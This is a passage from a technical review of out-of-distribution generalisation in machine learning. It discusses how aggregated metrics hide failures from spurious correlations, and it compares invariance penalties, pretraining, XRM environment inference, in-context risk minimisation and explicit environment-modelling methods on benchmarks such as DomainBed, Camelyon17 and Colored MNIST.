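Accuracy on the line doesn't prove that environmental features are harmless, because models also differ in general skill, which helps in every environment and can hide the damage. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for this damage by training hundreds or thousands of models on each dataset and recording which test examples each model got right. They then used an algorithm to search for a large subset of the test examples on which models that did better in training tended to do worse. The table shows the largest subsets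 with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Test examples | Size of the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Camelyon17, one new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Camelyon17, another new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS (trained on photos, paintings and cartoons, tested on sketches) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

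The correlation was 0.89 across all the camera-trap images but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000. That subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the images left out tended to show bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. Among the X-rays, models that performed better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or conditions of the lung lining.

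The correlation on the most frequently misclassified examples was weak, not negative, so these subsets are not just the hardest or worst-labelled examples. Salaudeen and colleagues also checked the result with models they had kept out of the search, but they used the same images that the algorithm had selected, so 77% isn't an estimate of the share of new patients at risk. A negative correlation could also arise without a misleading cue if the models trade one real skill for another, such as recognising animals by day for recognising them by night. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of new data, but a correlation of −0.3 shows only a modest tendency in that direction.

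A benchmark can also test a different kind of shift from the one a model will face. *OoD Bench* (2022) divides benchmarks into two groups by their dominant kind of shift, and finds that methods which do well on one group can have clear limitations on the other. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes the two kinds as *diversity shift*, where the test inputs come from a region that the training data did not cover, as in Proposition 1, and *correlation shift*, where a misleading correlation changes or reverses, as in Colored MNIST. A model that has learned to ignore colour may still fail on pictures with snow if it saw none in training.

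## What reduces distribution memorisation?

No known method prevents distribution memorisation in general. More varied training environments often help, as they did for game-playing agents, but not when every environment contains the same misleading cue. Pretraining can also help a lot. Penalties for differences between environments have rarely done much better than well-tuned ERM on realistic images. Some newer methods instead give the model information about its environment.

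### Restricting what the model can learn

A learner with fewer representations to choose from has fewer ways to fail in the target environment. Wu and colleagues think this is why the timing of the IRMv1 penalty mattered so much in their Colored MNIST experiment. The network failed in the target environment when they applied the penalty from the start, but its accuracy there improved significantly when they trained it for 190 steps before applying it.

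Wu and colleagues also found that the representation's parameters moved less than 8% as far in the second stage as in the first. They conclude that the first stage acts as pretraining, because it leaves only a small neighbourhood to search when training with the penalty.

The distances fit this explanation but don't prove it. The first stage is ordinary ERM, which follows colour on this dataset, so the neighbourhood surrounds a bad predictor. Another possible explanation is that a strong penalty at the start stops the network from learning anything useful, since a network that gives every image a score of zero has no penalty. After the first stage, the network may already have features for both shape and colour, so the penalty would only have to change how much each one counts.

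Pretraining on a large separate dataset restricts the learner in a similar way, especially if the pretrained layers stay frozen. On Camelyon17, a frozen network pretrained on everyday photographs made far fewer errors at the test hospital than one trained in full.

But a frozen network may lack the features that a task needs. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) trained classifiers on top of a small frozen network, ResNet18, and tested them on PACS, holding out each of its four picture styles in turn. ERM's accuracy was 93.2% on the easiest style and 37.6% on the hardest. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned a larger network and reached at least 78% on every style, though the difference in size probably explains some of the improvement.

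It is also hard to tell how much of a good result comes from pretraining. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) scores how well a pretrained model already matches each test image to its label, then uses the scores to split five common datasets into images that pretraining covers well and images that it covers poorly. A method that improves accuracy only on the well-covered images may just be making better use of pretraining. However, most of the images with the very lowest scores have wrong labels, so low accuracy on them is weak evidence against a method.

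Data augmentation, which alters training images at random, is a more targeted restriction. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way of removing features. For example, turning some images grey makes colour a less useful cue. Choosing the right alteration requires knowing which cue is misleading, and turning images grey does harm if colour really does help identify the class.

### Penalising differences between environments

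An invariance penalty raises the loss when the training environments differ in, for example, their best classifiers, features or gradients. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight other methods, most of which use some form of this idea. They trained 45,900 networks on the seven DomainBed datasets. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point, regardless of how they chose the settings.

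Their ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2 points. They attribute this to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, so some of the earlier progress may have been only apparent because the baselines were weak. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) draws the same lesson from DomainBed and sets up a standardised comparison of nine methods for models that combine several types of input.

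Some newer methods beat ERM in recent comparisons. The table shows the 2020 results alongside those in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026).

| Method | What it adds to ERM | Average over seven datasets, 2020 | PACS, 2020 | PACS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 67.0% | 85.7% | 83.8% |
| IRM | One classifier must suit every environment | 66.0% | 84.4% | 81.1% |
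| MMD | Matches feature distributions | 66.8% | 85.0% | 81.4% |
| CORAL | Matches the means and covariances of features | 67.2% | 86.0% | 83.5% |
| Fishr | Matches the variances of gradients | – | – | 85.5% |
| SAGM | Favours solutions that small changes to the weights barely affect | – | – | 86.4% |

In the 2026 study, Fishr scored 1.7 points higher than ERM and SAGM scored 2.6 points higher. But ERM scored 1.9 points higher in the 2020 study than in the 2026 one, which puts it about level with Fishr and 0.7 points behind SAGM. This comparison is rough because the two studies may differ in their set-up, but it suggests that how researchers train ERM matters about as much as which method they choose.

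Fine-tuning can also remove a new method's advantage. With the frozen network, the method proposed in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* had the best accuracy on all three datasets, with average gains of more than two points on PACS and more than four on another dataset. With the whole network fine-tuned and PACS photographs held out, it scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. This is only one test, and photographs are the easiest style in PACS.

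These benchmarks also have too few environments to test some of the methods properly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) evaluates a method that aims for low risk in most environments, not just on average. The method did better than ERM on average, but each dataset had only four or six environments, so the researchers could not compare how often each method fails badly.

There is a theoretical argument that most penalties control only part of the problem. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, assume that environments come from a common population and bound the difference between training and target risk using two quantities:

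- I(W; Dᵢ), the information that the trained weights W contain about training environment Dᵢ.
- I(R; D), the information that the features R contain about which environment an input came from.

I(W; Dᵢ) is close to a measure of distribution memorisation. Matching gradients across environments reduces I(W; Dᵢ) because the final weights are the sum of many gradient steps. If every environment would produce the same steps, the weights contain no information about which environments supplied the data. Matching features reduces I(R; D). Dong and colleagues conclude that a learner needs to match both gradients and features.

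However, I(R; D) is defined over the whole population of environments, and the learner can measure it only on the training environments. Their bound also limits only the probability of a large difference in risk, so a model can satisfy it and still fail completely in a rare environment, like the one with snow.

In practice, penalties can also stop working once a network fits every training example. Memorisation-aware training and the two-stage algorithm of Wald and colleagues are both designed to prevent this.

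### Inferring the environments

Most of these methods require a label for the environment each example came from, and many datasets don't include one. Older methods for inferring environments train a deliberately weak classifier and put the examples it gets wrong in a separate environment. This works only if the classifier has learned the misleading cue and little else, so researchers have to stop training at the right moment, which they usually choose using validation data with human labels for the groups. Without those labels, the worst-group accuracy of one such method, "just train twice", drops from 86.7% to 71.2% on Waterbirds.

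Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, avoid the need for human labels. Their method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), works as follows:

1. Split the training data at random and train one network on each half.
2. During training, have each network predict the labels of the examples it doesn't train on. If it confidently disagrees with a label, usually replace that label with its prediction.
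3. At the end, compare both networks' predictions with the original labels. Examples that both networks get right form one environment, and the rest form the other.

With k classes and a confidence of p, the probability of replacing a label in the second step is

(p − 1/k) · k/(k − 1).

With two classes, a prediction with confidence p replaces the label with probability 2p − 1, which is 90% at 95% confidence and 10% at 55% confidence.

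Suppose one network hasn't trained on a particular picture of a landbird on water, and is 95% confident that it shows a waterbird. XRM will probably relabel the picture as a waterbird. The other network, which trains on this picture, then can't memorise it as an exception and learns to rely even more on the background. By the end, both networks get most of the exceptions wrong, which is how XRM finds them. XRM chooses the settings that lead to the most replaced labels.

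Pezeshki and colleagues then combined the inferred environments with the original labels to form groups, and trained a new model to do well on the worst group. This is similar to min-max ERM, with groups in place of environments. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.1%, compared with 86.5% using human group labels and 66.4% for ERM. (This is the earlier method that did about as well as memorisation-aware training.)

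XRM averaged 78.1% over seven datasets, compared with 70.1% for human labels. The whole advantage comes from Colored MNIST, where the human labels were useless and gave 10.1%. Without that dataset, XRM averages 79.5% and human labels 80.1%. XRM is also not much better than BAM, the closest competing method. BAM scored 89.1% on Waterbirds, and its average over four datasets was 79.8%, compared with 80.4% for XRM.

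The results were weaker on DomainBed, which tests models on a new environment. Pezeshki and colleagues trained CORAL with XRM's environments and with the real ones. XRM's environments gave higher accuracy on the camera-trap dataset (49.6% against 48.5%) but lower accuracy on the other four.

XRM assumes that networks learn the misleading feature first. To show what happens when this is false, Pezeshki and colleagues made versions of Colored MNIST in which colour, the easier feature, is the invariant one.

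| Accuracy of each feature in the pooled training data | Invariant feature | ERM in the target | XRM in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% |
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% |

The pooled training data are identically distributed in the top two rows, and likewise in the bottom two, so no method that uses only the pooled data can identify the invariant feature. A method with real environment labels could, because only one feature's relation to the label changes between the training environments.

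XRM also needs exceptions in the training data. In CoinRun's training levels, running right always led to the coin, so XRM would have no mistakes from which to infer a second environment.

### Letting the model see its environment

Invariance methods try to remove information about the environment. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) argues that they remove too much, and proposes giving the model more of this information instead.

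Suppose a patch of tissue is abnormal if it is darker than the average slide from the same hospital. No rule based on a single image can work at every hospital, because the averages differ. But a model can use the same rule everywhere if it compares each patch with the hospital's average, which it can estimate from unlabelled images from that hospital.

*In-context risk minimisation* (ICRM) trains a transformer to use such images. Each training step draws a sequence of images from one environment, and the transformer predicts each image's label from that image and the ones before it. In a new environment, it does the same with the images it has received so far. This context contains no labels, unlike the prompts in the regression experiments.

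Gupta and colleagues tested ICRM on handwriting (FEMNIST, where each writer is an environment), rotated digits, Camelyon17, and photographs with various kinds of corruption (Tiny ImageNet-C). They also trained a version whose context mixed images from all the training environments. The table gives average accuracy in new environments.

| Dataset | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 context images | Trained on mixed context, 100 context images |
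|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Rotated digits | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

The context clearly helps on handwriting, and it helps much more when each training sequence comes from a single writer, as we would expect if the model learns to adapt to the writer.

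The largest gain, on Camelyon17, has a different cause. Gupta and colleagues think training with context produced better features. The model can't have been adapting to the new hospital, because ICRM did slightly better without any context at test time, and mixing the hospitals during training made almost no difference. The transformer alone doesn't explain the gain, because the same architecture trained by ERM without context scored only 50.1%.

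Context can also mislead, because unlabelled images may show that the inputs form two clusters but not which cluster has which label. Gupta and colleagues prove, for a Gaussian model, that an in-context learner can make the best possible predictions in a new environment if that environment's clusters are closer to those of some training environment than to those of any training environment with the labels swapped.

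The earlier Gaussian example with two environmental features fails this condition. In the target, examples with label +1 have an average of (0.5, −1, −1), where the first number is the invariant feature. In the first training environment, the average is (0.5, 1, 0) for label +1 and (−0.5, −1, 0) for label −1. The target's +1 cluster is therefore closer to the training cluster with the opposite label (squared distance 2) than to the one with the same label (squared distance 5). The second training environment gives the same distances. A learner that labels each target cluster by its nearest training cluster would swap the labels and be wrong 93.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the best predictor for the target.

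ICRM can also memorise its training environments if there are few of them, as transformers did with regression tasks. Gupta and colleagues warn that in-context learners might learn misleading correlations that are strong in particular environments.

### Modelling the environment's effect

Two methods from 2026 state explicitly how an environment can affect the data. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, give each training environment its own adjustment:

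score = β·f(x) + γₑ, with γₑ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².

Here f is a neural network that all environments share, and γₑ raises or lowers every score in environment e. In the example of two hospitals with different disease rates, a network trained with ERM can lower its training loss by recognising the scanner. If γₑ already accounts for most of the difference in rates, recognising the scanner lowers the loss only slightly further.

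At a new hospital the adjustment is unknown, so the method averages its predictions over the normal distribution. If the model only has to choose between two labels, this averaging doesn't change its choice, which depends only on whether β·f(x) is positive. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from what f learned in training.

In simulations where environments differed only by a constant shift, the method came close to the best possible predictor. It also beat ERM and IRM when the shift depended on the input as well. It had the highest accuracy at new hospitals in Camelyon17 and on four tests of predicting how molecules behave. On two of the molecular tests, however, its rounded accuracy was the same in every repeat (82.8% and 86.6%). A model that always predicted the more common label would show the same pattern, so these two results may be less impressive than they look.

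The other method estimates which training environments an input resembles. Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes*, assume that each input reflects a hidden state, such as a patient's condition. Environments differ in how common each state is, but a given state always leads to the same distribution of inputs and labels. Their method, EmBER, predicts

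p(y | x) = Σₑ p(e | x) · pₑ(y | x),

where p(e | x) is the estimated probability that x came from training environment e, and pₑ is the prediction for that environment.

This is a softer version of the classifier that recognises the environment and applies that environment's rule. It can work in a new environment because the link between hidden state and label is the same in every environment, and only the frequency of each state differs.

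EmBER had the best average results in all five experiments, but some of the gains were small:

| Task | Measure | EmBER | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation that fits the assumptions | Accuracy | 92.8% | 57.7% | 57.3% |
| Colored MNIST variant | Accuracy | 78.7% | 65.0% | 74.7% |
| Telling quasars from stars in a new part of the sky | Accuracy | 92.1% | 89.7% | 89.1% |
| Detecting bowel cancer from gut bacteria | Accuracy | 59.1% | 58.7% | 58.8% |
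| Predicting sepsis in intensive care | AUC | 0.740 | 0.692 | 0.724 |

For bowel cancer, accuracy barely changed, but EmBER's probabilities were much better than those of ERM and IRM. In the quasar task, EmBER gave the most weight to the same training region for every test object, and that region's data most closely resembled the test data.

EmBER could go wrong in the earlier example of the two hospitals, where the same signs of disease meant a probability of 81% at hospital A, 9% at B and 53% at the new hospital. To predict 53%, EmBER would need to give A a weight of about 60%. But if the new hospital uses the same scanner as B, EmBER may give nearly all the weight to B and predict close to 9%. The scanner breaks the assumption that a given condition always produces the same distribution of images. As Slavutsky and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can test such assumptions directly, because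 the hidden state is unobserved.

So far, the evidence for ICRM and for both 2026 methods comes mainly from the researchers who proposed them. Independent comparisons are worth waiting for, since many earlier methods also beat ERM in the papers that introduced them but had little or no advantage over it in DomainBed's tests.

### Should a model discard information about its environment?

Supporters of invariance want to discard this information because it lets a model look up a rule that will be useless in a new environment. Critics reply that the best prediction can depend on the environment. If two hospitals use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia, the same X-ray should get different labels. Slavutsky and Blei point out that in general no representation of the image alone can then satisfy the invariance condition.

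The cost of not knowing the environment has an exact size. With cross-entropy loss, any predictor that sees only the input X has an average loss at least

I(Y; E | X)

higher than that of a predictor that also knows the environment E and uses the best rule for it. This is the information that the environment gives about the label once the input is known. Slavutsky and Blei and Dong and colleagues both derive this limit. For example, if an image implies an 81% chance of disease at hospital A and 9% at B, and such images come equally often from both, the best single answer is 45%, which is far off at both hospitals.

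Discarding information about the environment doesn't make predictions worse if the environment doesn't affect the label once the invariant features are known, and the input fully reveals those features. Slavutsky and Blei prove that, under these conditions, the best representation with no surplus information is invariant. Clear photographs of animals nearly meet these conditions, because the animal's features are visible and its label doesn't depend on which camera took the picture. But in a dark or blurred photograph, knowing which animals live nearby helps identify the animal, even though the definition of a bobcat is the same everywhere.

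A model should keep information about the environment if the best prediction depends on the environment and the model can measure the relevant properties of a new one. Identifying the scanner doesn't reveal a new hospital's disease rate. The average brightness of a hospital's images is more useful, because the model can compute it from a new hospital's images and apply the same rule.

The choice also depends on the goal. Slavutsky and Blei aim for a low average loss over environments from the same population as the training ones, so a cue that usually works is worth using. IRM is designed to protect against the worst environment, where the same cue may mislead the model. If a new hospital can't provide even unlabelled images in advance and a bad failure would be costly, it is safer to discard the cue and accept a somewhat higher average loss.
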